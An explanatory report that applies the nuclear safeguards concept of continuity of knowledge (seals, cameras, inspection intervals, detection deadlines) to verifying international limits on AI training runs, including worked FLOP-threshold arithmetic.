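# Continuity of knowledge in verifying agreements on AI development

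## What is continuity of knowledge, and why consider it for AI agreements?

Continuity of knowledge is a term from nuclear inspection. It means having uninterrupted, authentic information about something already verified, good enough to support a conclusion without checking it again from scratch. For example, an inspector who has measured a container of plutonium can't watch it for years afterward, so the inspector seals the container and leaves a camera running. If the seal and the recordings are in order at the next visit, the old measurement is still valid.

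Researchers have proposed agreements between states to limit AI development, and anyone checking compliance would face a version of the same problem. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre on the day of a visit, but would find it much harder to establish what those chips had computed in the month before. Few writers have directly connected the nuclear idea with AI, so most of the links between the two are inferences from work on one or the other.

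### How nuclear safeguards work

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses measures called safeguards to check that states keep their nuclear material in peaceful use. The main legal basis for safeguards is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970. Under the treaty, parties without nuclear weapons accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities.

The state first declares what material it has and where. For a single facility, the declaration is an itemised list of the material's type, quantity, location and physical form. Inspectors then visit, take measurements and compare their results with the records. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) treats this accounting as fundamental and everything else as a complement. The main complement is containment and surveillance, which uses seals, enclosures, cameras and sensors to cover the time when no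 inspector is present. A seal is meant to show whether someone has opened the container since the inspector left, not to keep anyone out.

Each year the agency reports its conclusions. It does not offer certainty, only what it calls credible assurance, and it relies on the risk of early detection to put states off cheating. (How early is early enough depends on how fast the missing material could become a bomb.)

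Inspectors have to judge whether a state's declaration is correct, meaning that what it declared is true, and whether it is complete, meaning that the state declared everything it should have. A flawless record at a declared plant is no evidence against a secret plant elsewhere. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports that the IAEA's older system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and that Iraq came close to a nuclear weapon despite inspections. The agency began a reform programme in 1993, which led in 1997 to a model agreement giving it wider access and more information. Baker found no known major failure where that stronger system applied.

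Continuity of knowledge mostly serves correctness. Inspectors can only keep up knowledge of something they have already seen.

### Defining the term

*A Global Perspective on Continuity of Knowledge*, Blair and Rowe's account of a 2014 panel of safeguards specialists, describes the concept as "often used but rarely defined". The IAEA's own glossary has no entry for it but uses the phrase in other entries. There, containment maintains continuity of knowledge of items by preventing anyone from reaching or moving them undetected. Surveillance maintains it for nuclear material, the agency's equipment and "site activities". A sealing system is supposed to ensure it for the "identity and integrity" of what is inside. Together, these entries suggest that the inspector is meant to keep knowing that an object is the same one, in the same condition, and that any movement would have left a trace.

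Bean, Blair and Pickett, three researchers who worked at US national laboratories, give a fuller definition in *Attaining and Maintaining a Continuity of Knowledge to Draw Safeguards Conclusions*. They define continuity of knowledge as the outcome of a system of information about "an item or activity". The information must be uninterrupted and authentic, and must give the IAEA enough insight to conclude that nobody is diverting nuclear material from peaceful purposes.

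In this definition, "uninterrupted" allows for gaps between checks. Bean and colleagues accept periodic checks as long as they are frequent enough to catch the diversion in question. "Authentic" means that the data come from the inspector's instrument and that nobody has altered them on the way. How much insight is enough depends on the conclusion inspectors want to draw. For example, camera footage of an unmoved container supports a claim about its location, but supports a claim about its contents only if somebody measured them first. Bean and colleagues therefore insist that inspectors must attain the knowledge before they can maintain it. Because continuity of knowledge is an outcome, buying cameras is not enough to achieve it.

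The words "or activity" make the definition more useful for AI, because a training run is something people do with machines, and it eventually ends. The version that Blair and Rowe put to their panel mentions only an item.

Some panellists wanted to broaden the concept to cover trade analysis, nuclear forensics and the search for undeclared sites. Defined that broadly, it becomes hard to distinguish from intelligence work in general. The narrower sense is more useful because inspectors can identify when they lost continuity of knowledge, and then ask what they can still justifiably believe.

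When inspectors can measure an item again at each visit, as they often can, continuity of knowledge still allows fewer and shorter inspections, with less radiation exposure and less disruption for the operator. But sometimes they can't measure again. Bean and colleagues give the example of spent reactor fuel in a deep geological repository. Once the operator has backfilled the tunnels, nobody will measure that fuel again, and inspectors must rely on watching the entrance and listening for undeclared digging. Blair and Rowe likewise report that in some cases, including operations, nothing can adequately replace the information lost in a gap. A finished computation looks more like these cases than like a container on a shelf, which can be measured again, although this comparison is an inference that neither paper makes.

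Chain of custody is a related idea. Blair and Rowe use the term for periods when the inspecting party physically controls an item, and use continuity of knowledge for periods when inspectors only collect continuous information about it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation, uses chain of custody differently. Its guide *Chain of Custody, Tags, Seals & Tamper-Indicating Enclosures* includes establishing where an item came from, tracking it between facilities and confirming that nobody has altered it, and doesn't mention who holds it. Blair and Rowe's distinction is more helpful here because developers would want to keep their chips in their own buildings, doing paid work, so an AI inspectorate would normally have information about the chips without possessing them.

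Blair and Rowe add that both ideas will matter most in arms control, where the parties may forbid measurement altogether. AI may be more like arms control than civilian nuclear power in this respect, since a company is unlikely to let a rival state's inspectors examine its best model.

### Chips, training runs and weights

The models at issue consist largely of a very long list of numbers called weights. A training run is the computation that sets those numbers. The developer repeatedly feeds the model data, measures its errors and adjusts the weights slightly, using thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months. The resulting weights are stored in a file, and anyone who obtains a copy can run the model without repeating the training.

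The size of a training run is usually measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a chip, such as a multiplication. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, while a run's size is the total number of FLOP from start to finish.

Most proposals for verification start from the chips and the computing they do, often called "compute". The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives the reasons. Training frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, takes enormous amounts of computing, and the amount had roughly doubled every six months for a decade. The data centres that supply it are large physical sites, so they are relatively easy to detect. Inspectors can count the chips and rate their speed. Few companies own enough chips for this training, and a single manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones. Data,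 algorithms and model weights, by contrast, are easy to copy and share.

The nuclear comparison is appealing because chips, like nuclear material, are a scarce physical input that inspectors can count. The Board comes close to the idea of continuity of knowledge without using the term. Its options include tamper-detecting power meters and network monitors, fitted to existing hardware, that could remotely authenticate their readings and confirm their own "uninterrupted integrity". The Board also notes that such devices cannot reveal what the chips are computing, so an inspector could have an unbroken, authentic record and still lack the information needed to judge compliance.

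### What kinds of agreement?

Baker imagines a few leading countries agreeing that an independent safety auditor must approve in advance any training run with certain high-risk characteristics, such as computing above some threshold. Baker also gives the example of a rule that training must stop if a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks reaches a set level on an objective test. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a notification system in which a developer would tell its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company supplying the computing would verify the notification before granting access. The Board cites, among other works, a 2023 proposal by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil for a treaty setting a global cap on compute. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) called for a pact that would have shared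 warning signs and enforceable brakes and would not depend on trust between the two countries.

To verify a computing threshold, an inspector needs to know how much computing went into a run. To verify a capability limit, the inspector also needs access to the model and some assurance that the model being tested is the one the developer is training.

As of early December 2026, no international agreement limiting AI development with verification of this kind is in force. The closest development is a US-Chinese announcement in September. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the White House as saying that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November. ("Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI.) *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) quotes the two governments'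 statements, which describe talks to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about incidents. The quoted passages include no limits on training and no inspections. Two months later, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) still described verification as something that could widen the scope for cooperation between the two countries.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board points to domestic legislation and initiatives in the EU, the United States and China that involve audits and require developers to report on their own systems. It adds that self-reporting is no substitute for outside verification. This objection applies even more strongly between rival states.

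### Mapping the IAEA's tools to AI

Many writers have debated whether the world needs an "IAEA for AI", and a good number reject the analogy. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, sets that debate aside and looks for AI counterparts, for both model development and compute, to 24 tools that the IAEA's safeguards department uses to evaluate states. The feasibility assessment considers technical complexity, the need for cooperation between countries, the willingness of those who would have to act, and the time required. Krawec discusses three of the tools at length.

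| IAEA tool | AI counterpart | Krawec's feasibility rating |
|---|---|---|
| Open Source Information System: a database of published material relevant to safeguards | A public database of model releases, research papers, patents and chip shipments | High |
| Voluntary Reporting Scheme: states share more than their agreements require | Developers publish summaries of computing use, incidents and test results | Medium |
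| Physical Inventory Listing: an itemised list of the nuclear material at a facility | A confidential list of the chips and other hardware in a data centre | Low |

The database rates highest because independent researchers could build it without anyone's consent. The IAEA's version collects items automatically twice a day, and analysts spend between five minutes and an hour daily confirming or discarding them. Developers already do some voluntary reporting in the "system cards" they publish with new models, but this lasts only as long as they are willing. The hardware list would need a central authority with the power to demand it, and none exists.

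The ratings are Krawec's judgements about what people could set up soon, not about the strength of the evidence each tool would provide. A database of news reports might give inspectors a reason to look somewhere, and a voluntary report gives them a claim to check. Krawec considers the inventory the least feasible tool, yet only the inventory, once inspectors had verified it, would supply the baseline that seals and cameras could then preserve for continuity of knowledge. None of the three worked cases deals with the time between inspections.

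### An illustrative agreement

An invented case makes the problem easier to handle. Suppose that a group of states agrees that anyone planning a training run above 10^26 FLOP must declare it and accept monitoring. One declared data centre has 100,000 chips. Each has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second and on average achieves 40% of it. The figures are illustrative and come from no actual treaty or site. The arithmetic is short:

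- 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second for the whole site
- 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

So the data centre needs about a month to reach the threshold, and could do so twelve times in a year.

Correctness would mean, for instance, that the site has 100,000 chips and that a declared run was as large as the developer said. Completeness would mean that there was no undeclared run at the site and no undeclared second data centre elsewhere in the state. Inspectors could attain knowledge of the hardware by counting the chips and recording their identities, and try to maintain it with seals on the racks and cameras in the halls.

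Now suppose they do this on 1 March and return on 31 March to find every seal intact and every chip in place. For a sealed container of plutonium, that result would give an inspector most of what they wanted. But in the data centre, the operator could have spent all of March on an undeclared run above the threshold and sent the weights out over the network without moving any chips.

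## How do inspectors keep continuity of knowledge, and how do they judge it lost?

In the invented data centre, intact seals could not rule out a month of undeclared training, because seals only show that an earlier finding still holds. Nuclear inspectors first measure an item, then put it under seal or in view of a camera. They return at intervals to check the seals and recordings, and measure the item again if the check fails.

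Inspectors measure an item either by taking a small sample for chemical analysis or by reading the radiation it emits, without opening it. They also record what identifies the item, such as a unique number on its container. Sometimes the IAEA seals material that nobody has verified yet, to "freeze" it as it is until inspectors can measure it.

### Seals and cameras

A sealing system consists of a container, a wire or cable that holds it shut, and a seal. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011), inspectors have to examine all three. Someone could cut through the back of the container and weld it up again without touching the seal, so the agency also has a laser system for scanning container surfaces.

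A passive seal has no electronics. In the traditional version, a metal cap and base close over the ends of a wire, and the inside of the cap has random scratches and smears of solder that are hard to copy. According to the IAEA's *Small device big effect*, the inspector looks over the wire and the enclosure, cuts the wire and takes the pieces to headquarters in Vienna, where staff compare the marks with earlier images, so the inspector leaves the site without a final answer. This is a lot of work for an agency whose inspectors, by the IAEA's count, verified about 27,900 seals in 2021. A newer passive seal comes with a reader that gives the result on the spot. In October 2022 the IAEA planned to deploy this seal more widely from 2023 and eventually to replace all the metal ones.

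An active seal has a battery and a circuit that monitors the loop continuously. The model the IAEA described in 2011 sends a pulse of light through a fibre-optic cable about eight times a second and logs the date, time and duration of every opening. If anyone opens the housing, the seal erases the cryptographic keys it needs to communicate and becomes unusable. With an active seal, an inspector can use the logged times to check what the cameras recorded during each opening, whereas a passive seal shows only that someone opened the container at some point since the last visit.

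Cameras take pictures at intervals, which depend on how long the activity inspectors are looking for would stay in view. If moving a fuel cask past the lens takes ten minutes, a picture every five minutes will catch it. This produces many thousands of images, so inspectors use software that picks out the ones where something moved in a chosen part of the scene. If the lights fail, the recordings eventually become inconclusive, so the agency developed a battery-powered backup lamp.

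### Can inspectors trust the data?

Cameras and electronic seals spend months in a building run by the inspected party, so inspectors need to authenticate the data, which means confirming that it is genuine. Encryption serves a different purpose, which is to keep other people from reading the data. *Applying Knowledge Retention to Preserve a Core Safeguards Technical Area* (Peter-Stein, Smartt and Corbin, 2019) traces the cryptographic methods now used for authentication to a fibre-optic seal that Sandia National Laboratories, a US weapons laboratory, began developing in the mid-1980s. Sandia later built seals for spent-fuel stores that constantly send authenticated, encrypted reports by radio. Where the state allows it, an on-site receiver forwards the reports to IAEA headquarters in Vienna.

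Instruments also send what the IAEA calls state-of-health data, which show whether the equipment is working and would include signs of trouble such as a failing battery or an unexplained restart. If these data arrive often enough, the agency can repair a fault before it leaves a long gap in the record. Without them, inspectors might not learn until their next visit that a camera had stopped months earlier.

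Authentication cannot show whether a camera is viewing the real scene. If an operator placed a photograph of a full storage room in front of the lens, a genuine camera would send authentic pictures of the photograph. In 2011 the IAEA was developing a laser range finder to guard against this kind of trick. The agency also has independent specialists try to defeat its sealing and unattended monitoring systems.

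### What a broken seal means

The 2001 edition of the IAEA's glossary sorts the results from seals and cameras into three kinds. A result is "acceptable" if the device worked as specified, its data support the operator's declaration and there is no sign of tampering. A broken seal or an interruption in the lighting can make the result "not acceptable". A result can be "inconclusive" because of normal activity that the operator had declared in advance, such as moving equipment in a way that blocked the camera.

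None of these results proves theft, since people also break seals by accident or to get in during an emergency. In its 2022 glossary, the IAEA defines an anomaly as an unusual observable condition that might result from diversion or misuse, or another problem that restricts its ability to reach a conclusion. Evidence of tampering and refusal of access are both possible anomalies. In either case, inspectors have lost some of the basis for their conclusion and have to find out whether anything is missing.

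If a seal is broken, inspectors try to measure the material it protected. If all of it is there, the broken seal no longer casts doubt on whether material was diverted. If they can't measure it, the doubt remains. In January 2026, for example, the IAEA (2026) told Iran that without declarations and access it could not conclude that no material had been diverted, though it did not conclude that any had been.

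Blair and Rowe report from their panel that it is easy to tell when continuity of knowledge has been lost but hard to establish that it has been kept. Their test is whether inspectors can trace their conclusion, through data they trust, back to something known to be true. But loss is easy to identify only once somebody looks, and Blair and Rowe list automatic detection among the technologies inspectors still need.

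### Paired systems

Some material is very hard to measure a second time, such as spent reactor fuel in dry storage, which may stay inside heavy casks for decades. In these cases the IAEA normally uses dual containment and surveillance, which means two devices covering every plausible way of removing the material. The 2001 edition of the IAEA's glossary explains that the two must work independently and must not share a way of failing or being defeated. A seal and a camera would qualify, as would two different kinds of seal, but two identical cameras on the same power supply would not.

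The method is in use today. The IAEA's Director General reported in August 2025 that the agency had approved a paired system for a dry storage facility in Brazil during the previous year.

### Putting a number on confidence

Bean and colleagues tried to turn these practices into a model. For any one method, such as a seal, they express confidence that continuity has been maintained as a percentage, and calculate it by multiplying the factors it depends on:

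confidence in a method = initial knowledge × effect of elapsed time × surveillance × authentication × …

Suppose these factors are 0.98 for the original measurement, 0.95 for the effect of elapsed time and 0.97 for authentication, and ignore the rest. Multiplying them gives about 0.90. Multiplying makes sense because one complete failure should ruin the result. An excellent original measurement doesn't help if the data might be forged. The calculation assumes the factors are independent, as Bean and colleagues do for simplicity.

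Inspectors' confidence in what they know about an item is highest just after a measurement and declines over time, as the chance grows that someone has moved the item or a monitor has failed. It drops suddenly when equipment fails and rises again after a successful check. If it falls below some threshold, inspectors can no longer rely on what they knew and have to verify the item again in full. With a passive seal, confidence declines for long periods between visits and recovers at each one, while with an active seal it stays nearly constant because the device checks itself so often.

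Bean and colleagues combine several methods by taking a weighted average of their confidence scores. This is a serious fault in the model, because adding a weaker method lowers overall confidence. For example, if a seal scores 0.9 and inspectors add a camera that scores 0.5, equal weights reduce overall confidence to 0.7. Giving the camera a fifth of the seal's weight still reduces it to 0.83. Yet Bean and colleagues also equate confidence with the probability of sensing tampering. On that interpretation, two independent devices would both miss the tampering with probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so the combined figure should be 0.95.

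They describe the average as a significant simplification and warn that methods may share a cause of failure. But these caveats don't justify the result, because even if the camera caught only tampering that the seal would also have caught, the combined chance of detection would still be 0.9.

It is also a mistake to treat the chance of detecting tampering as confidence that none has occurred. A seal that records an unauthorised opening has worked as intended, but continuity has been lost. After a clean result, how sure inspectors should be depends partly on how likely cheating was beforehand. If that likelihood was 10% and the equipment catches 90% of attempts without false alarms, a clean result reduces it to about 1%. If it was 50%, the same result reduces it to about 9%.

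Checks don't always restore knowledge of the period since the last visit. An intact passive seal is evidence about that whole period, but replacing a dead camera improves knowledge only from then on. Inspectors can make up for the weeks the camera missed if they are tracking a quantity of plutonium, because they can measure whether it is still there, but not if they need to know about an activity that has finished.

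So inspectors shouldn't use the formulas to calculate anything important. The general picture, in which confidence declines, drops and recovers, is more useful, provided inspectors ask what each check is evidence of.

### Must both devices work?

Bean and colleagues present their graded scale as a departure from IAEA practice. Under the 2001 edition of the IAEA's glossary, a paired system gives an acceptable result only if both devices worked as specified, both sets of data support the declaration and neither shows signs of tampering. The 2022 edition still describes paired systems but has no entry for this rule. Bean and colleagues interpret the rule to mean that confidence falls to zero if either device fails. This is a little harsh, since an unacceptable result leads to follow-up actions laid down for the facility, which need not always mean measuring everything again.

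Still, under the strict rule, adding a second device makes an acceptable result less likely, although the result is stronger when it comes. If each device has a 95% chance of getting through the year without a fault, the chance that both do is only about 90%. This works against one purpose of pairing, which is to avoid having to re-measure material that is difficult to reach. The rule also means that an operator could create work for inspectors by repeatedly causing small faults.

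The advantage of the strict rule is that nobody has to agree on the numbers. Bean and colleagues themselves ask what should happen to overall confidence if a seal appears broken but the camera in the same area shows nothing undeclared, and say that the answer would require rigorous analysis of each technology. Until someone does that analysis, the parties using a graded scale can argue about whether 0.7 is good enough, and the state under inspection will usually think it is. A sensible compromise would be to let any failure trigger a follow-up, as the strict rule does, and use the remaining evidence to decide how extensive it should be.

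### How often should inspectors check?

Bean and colleagues borrow their answer from digital sound recording. A recorder measures a sound wave many times a second. Under the sampling theorem, it loses information if it measures less than twice as often as the fastest vibration in the sound repeats. Sampling too slowly can also create false patterns, which is how they explain why a moving car's wheels sometimes seem to turn backwards.

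Carried over to safeguards, this means checking at least twice in the time that a diversion would take. Their example is fresh low-enriched uranium fuel waiting to go into a reactor. A state that wanted a bomb would have to divert fuel containing 75 kg of uranium-235 and enrich it further in a secret plant. If analysis showed that this diversion would take twelve months, inspectors should check the store every six months or less. (Other materials are much quicker to turn into a weapon.)

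Each part of the system also needs to be checked at its own rate. In another example, an inspector looks at an electronic seal once a month, while the seal tests its connection to the data system every few seconds and tests itself for tampering every millisecond.

Ordinary reasoning leads to the same interval as the sampling theorem, which is not a good fit for a diversion because a diversion happens once and isn't a wave. If inspectors came once a year, a state could start a diversion the day after one visit and finish it the day before the next. If they came every six months, a visit would fall no later than halfway through, leaving at least six months to respond.

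This only works if the early stages leave something to see. If a twelve-month diversion were visible only in its last two months, six-monthly checks could miss it. The interval should depend on how long the evidence lasts as well as how long the whole plan takes. The invented data centre needs 29 days to reach the threshold, so under the rule inspectors would check it about every two weeks. But if they only looked at the seals on the racks, they could come every hour and still find nothing wrong.

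An operator who knows the inspection dates can plan around them. Suppose cheating leaves visible traces for 30 days. If inspectors visit twice a year on known dates, the operator can start just after a visit without risk of being caught. If they chose the two days at random, inspectors would catch about 16% of such attempts, and with twelve random visits a year they would catch about 64%. Random visits don't guarantee detection, but they prevent the operator from knowing when it is safe to cheat.

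The IAEA normally gives at least 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection at facilities with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week's notice elsewhere, but it may make some routine inspections without notice. For plants that make reactor fuel, it developed short-notice random inspections. The operator submits operating data to a secure electronic mailbox in near real time, for instance every day, and so commits to those data before it knows whether inspectors are coming. One purpose of these inspections is to catch "borrowing", where a plant covers a shortage by bringing in material from another site during the visit.

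Blair and Rowe record a proposal that random visits at short or no notice could maintain continuity of knowledge, which people usually expect continuous monitoring to provide. This stretches the term, since random visits only sample activity at a site. They are better thought of as a complement to seals and cameras. In 2025, the IAEA's Director General described better randomisation and more advanced technology as key to effective and efficient safeguards.

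### Storage, processing and transport

The difficulty of keeping continuity of knowledge depends on what happens to the material. Bean and colleagues distinguish three settings, of which storage is the simplest. Inspectors measure the material when it arrives, track it to its storage location with cameras and radiation detectors, and then check the container's identity, seals and radiation at intervals, possibly for decades.

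In bulk processing, the operator chops, dissolves, mixes or converts the material, so inspectors no longer have a particular item to watch. Even pouring the contents of one container into three others creates uncertainty, because some material stays behind in the first container, the pipes and the filters. Inspectors therefore need continuity of knowledge about the process and the facility as a whole. At a plant that reprocesses spent fuel, they would monitor tank levels, flow rates and acidity. At an enrichment plant, they would use scales and enrichment meters. One site can have both sealed containers in a vault and a busy process line next door.

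During transport, inspectors usually maintain continuity of knowledge with an active seal, fitted before departure and checked on arrival. An inspector should be present at both ends, or at least when the seal comes off, and has to confirm that whoever fitted the seal passed it through the hasp. Weighing the item or measuring its radiation can provide further confirmation. Many shippers object to live monitoring along the way because they consider it too sensitive or intrusive.

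A data centre shares features with each of these. The chips sit in racks like stored items, and the finished weights can be moved. But running the chips is most like bulk processing, because inspectors would need to know what the equipment was doing as well as whether it was still there.

### Alarms with nothing to hold the evidence

Process monitoring has its own problem, which is often overlooked, according to *The Problem with Continuity of Knowledge in Enrichment Plant Process Monitoring* (Curtis, 2009). The IAEA had recently approved a new approach to gas centrifuge enrichment plants, with more instruments in the process area. Suppose one of these instruments detects abnormal material, such as uranium enriched well beyond the declared level, while the inspectors are elsewhere and the plant keeps running. If nothing contains or tracks the material until they arrive, and they then find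 nothing unusual in the storage cylinders, it is unclear what they can do next. The alarm might have been false, or the operator might have moved or diluted the material.

Curtis argued that any instrument meant to identify such problems should come with a way to contain or monitor the material in the meantime. Most proposals available in 2009 involved rows of cameras, or seals that the plant's own staff would apply, and Curtis noted that these might themselves need a backup system. Relying on the operator's staff is a particular concern when inspectors suspect the operator.

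Inspectors can also have the operator wait until instrument data match its declarations. Before an operator welds a canister of spent fuel shut for long-term storage, inspectors have a last chance to settle any doubts about its contents. The IAEA's 2022 glossary describes a "near real time system" that compares the operator's declarations with instrument data and notifies the operator once they match, so that welding can go ahead. The IAEA reported in 2025 that it had implemented a first prototype, with the European Commission, for the spent-fuel repository in Finland. This approach suits a process with a natural stopping point. An enrichment plant runs continuously, and its operator would be much less willing to halt it whenever an instrument gave an odd reading.

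The same difficulty would arise if an instrument flagged suspicious activity in a data centre. By the time inspectors arrived, the chips could be doing ordinary work, and the inspectors might have nothing to examine unless a trustworthy record of the earlier computation remained.

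## How soon must a violation be detected?

The IAEA sets its detection deadlines by estimating how long a state would need to turn diverted material into parts for a bomb. The same reasoning applies to a training run, except that the developer has the model as soon as the run finishes, with no further manufacturing needed. Inspectors would therefore need to detect the violation before the run finished.

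### How the IAEA sets its deadlines

Under the IAEA's standard terms for agreements with states without nuclear weapons, safeguards aim for "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material, and aim to deter it "by the risk of early detection". The terms don't quantify these aims. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, reports that a group of technical experts considered the problem for several years and gave the agency its estimates in 1977. The group offered them as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, not as requirements.

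A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out. It allows for losses in manufacturing, so it differs from a critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction. Conversion time is how long a state would need to turn the material into finished metal components. The estimate assumes that the state has already built the plants it needs, tested the process on substitute materials and made all the non-nuclear parts. It leaves out the time needed to move the material to the plant and assemble the bomb.

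The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2001) has these values, along with the agency's goals for detecting a diversion:

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same, as oxide or another fresh compound | As above | 1–3 weeks | One month |
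| The same, in irradiated fuel | As above | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

Low-enriched uranium gets the longest deadline because it needs further enrichment. Spent fuel is so radioactive that a state would need a shielded plant to extract the plutonium.

In 2001 the IAEA held that the time allowed for detection should roughly match the conversion time. It used these detection goals to decide how often inspectors should check for an abrupt diversion, in which a state takes a significant quantity at once. Detecting small diversions that add up to a significant quantity over a year was left to accounting. Even in 2001, the agency could set longer goals for a state where it had concluded that there were no undeclared nuclear materials or activities, because a state with no secret conversion plant would have to build one first.

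The agency has since extended this reasoning. Its inspectors used to apply standard criteria to each type of facility, because they assumed that any state might have everything it needed to make a weapon. Now the agency analyzes the routes by which each state could acquire a significant quantity and draws up a plan for that state. For example, a state might divert declared spent fuel, secretly reprocess it at a declared plant, and convert the plutonium to metal at a hidden site.

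The IAEA's 2022 glossary defines detection time as the time available to detect one step on such a route. For a diversion, for example, it runs from the diversion until the end of the route. Planners then set a target, such as a required probability of detecting the diversion of a significant quantity within a given period. The quantities and conversion times are the same as in 2001, and timeliness is still part of the inspection goal for a facility. But the glossary's chapter on safeguards concepts no longer lists the goals of one month, three months and one year, and the deadline now depends more on what a particular state could do.

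### Is a month soon enough?

Cochran thought the conversion time for metal was about right. He estimated that Los Alamos made the last uranium components of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less in 1945. He found it puzzling that the detection goal was a month when the conversion time was seven to ten days, since a state could finish the components about three weeks before the deadline. He also thought both periods were far too short for diplomatic pressure to work, because the IAEA's staff would not have time to write a report for the agency's board, let alone for the board to take the matter to the UN Security Council. In practice, he wrote, limited resources and resistance from member states kept inspections less frequent than the goals required.

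The longer deadlines have a similar weakness. Cochran cites an Oak Ridge National Laboratory study of a small, crude reprocessing plant that a state could build in four to six months. The plant would produce its first 10 kg of plutonium metal about a week after starting up. If a state built the plant before diverting any fuel, most of the delay would be over before the time allowed for detection began.

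Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014), in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, add that inspectors may be slow to draw a conclusion even after they notice something. At plants that process plutonium in bulk, explaining a shortage may require dismantling the equipment and cleaning it carefully. Inspectors risk a false alarm if they report a possible diversion straight away, but may miss the deadline if they wait until they are sure. Kuperman and colleagues also object to relaxing inspections at declared plants because of a favourable judgement about the state as a whole. That approach relies on the IAEA finding every secret plant in the country, and on nobody taking the material to a second country for processing.

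One reply, suggested by the stated objective of safeguards, is that deterrence needs only a risk of early detection. Suppose inspectors visit a store every 30 days and the state can't predict the day. A ten-day conversion would then have a one in three chance of overlapping with a visit. If it didn't, inspectors would still discover the loss within the month, and the state would face the consequences with enough material for perhaps one bomb. The ten-day figure also assumes years of secret preparation, which other states might notice.

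This is a reasonable defence of monthly inspections, but accepting it means accepting most of what Cochran said. Inspectors who come once a month cannot be relied on to give warning before a state has its components. They can only make the attempt riskier, and the IAEA itself describes the deterrent effect of safeguards as essentially impossible to quantify. So "timely" has two meanings. Preventing a weapon requires other states to learn of the diversion early enough to stop it, while deterring one requires a good enough chance of detection and a penalty that will still hurt afterwards.

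### A FLOP threshold in place of the significant quantity

The closest equivalent of a significant quantity for AI is a threshold on the FLOP used in a training run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses the size of the initial training run as a proxy for danger because nobody understands the dangers well enough to verify a ban on dangerous development directly. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes thresholds as an "initial filter" for models that may pose a high risk.

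Several laws already use training-compute thresholds. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A California law passed in 2025 sets its threshold at 10^26, as did a 2023 US executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. Crossing one of these thresholds creates duties for the developer, such as reporting or assessing risks, but doesn't make the training illegal.

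*International Agreements on AI Safety* notes that proposals for international agreements generally set lower thresholds. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares proposals whose strict limits vary a thousandfold, from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is at the bottom of that range. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Developers would have to report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP in advance, get approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and accept monitoring. Further training of existing models would have a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP. These limits are strict by current standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

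A FLOP threshold has a much weaker basis than a significant quantity. Physics determines roughly how much plutonium a bomb needs, although Cochran's organisation, the Natural Resources Defense Council, argued that the IAEA's values for plutonium and highly enriched uranium were about eight times too high. Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities, and they call their numbers best guesses. They set the ban below the level they expect to be dangerous, partly to leave a margin for better algorithms, which steadily reduce the computing needed for a given capability.

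### From threshold to run time

Once an agreement has a threshold, finding the time needed to reach it is simple:

run time = threshold ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved)

At the chip speeds of the invented data centre (40% of a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second), the times are:

| Threshold | Where it appears | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 1,000,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
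| 10^22 | Reporting line in the draft by Scher and colleagues | 42 minutes | 4 minutes | 25 seconds |
| 10^24 | Ban in the same draft | 2.9 days | 7 hours | 42 minutes |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | 29 days | 2.9 days | 7 hours |
| 10^26 | California law; the invented agreement | 289 days | 29 days | 2.9 days |
| 10^27 | Highest strict limit that Koopmanschap and Barten found | 7.9 years | 289 days | 29 days |

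A million chips is a lot for one project, but not an absurd number. It would be about 5% of the world's frontier AI chips, which the research group Epoch AI puts at 20.2 million in an estimate cited by Koopmanschap and Barten.

The run time corresponds to the conversion time for nuclear material. Conversion time is counted from when a state removes the material from its declared use, and run time from when the operator switches the chips to an undeclared run. A 29-day run is comparable to the few weeks it takes to convert plutonium oxide, and a 2.9-day run is shorter than any conversion time in the IAEA's table.

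The IAEA's estimates assume, as a worst case, that the violator has already finished its preparations, which would be the normal situation for an AI developer. A state planning to convert plutonium in ten days needs a secret plant, a tested process and weapon parts, and other governments could discover any of these. A company that trains AI models already has the chips, code, data and staff. The argument that preparations may expose a violator is therefore much weaker for AI, at least at declared sites.

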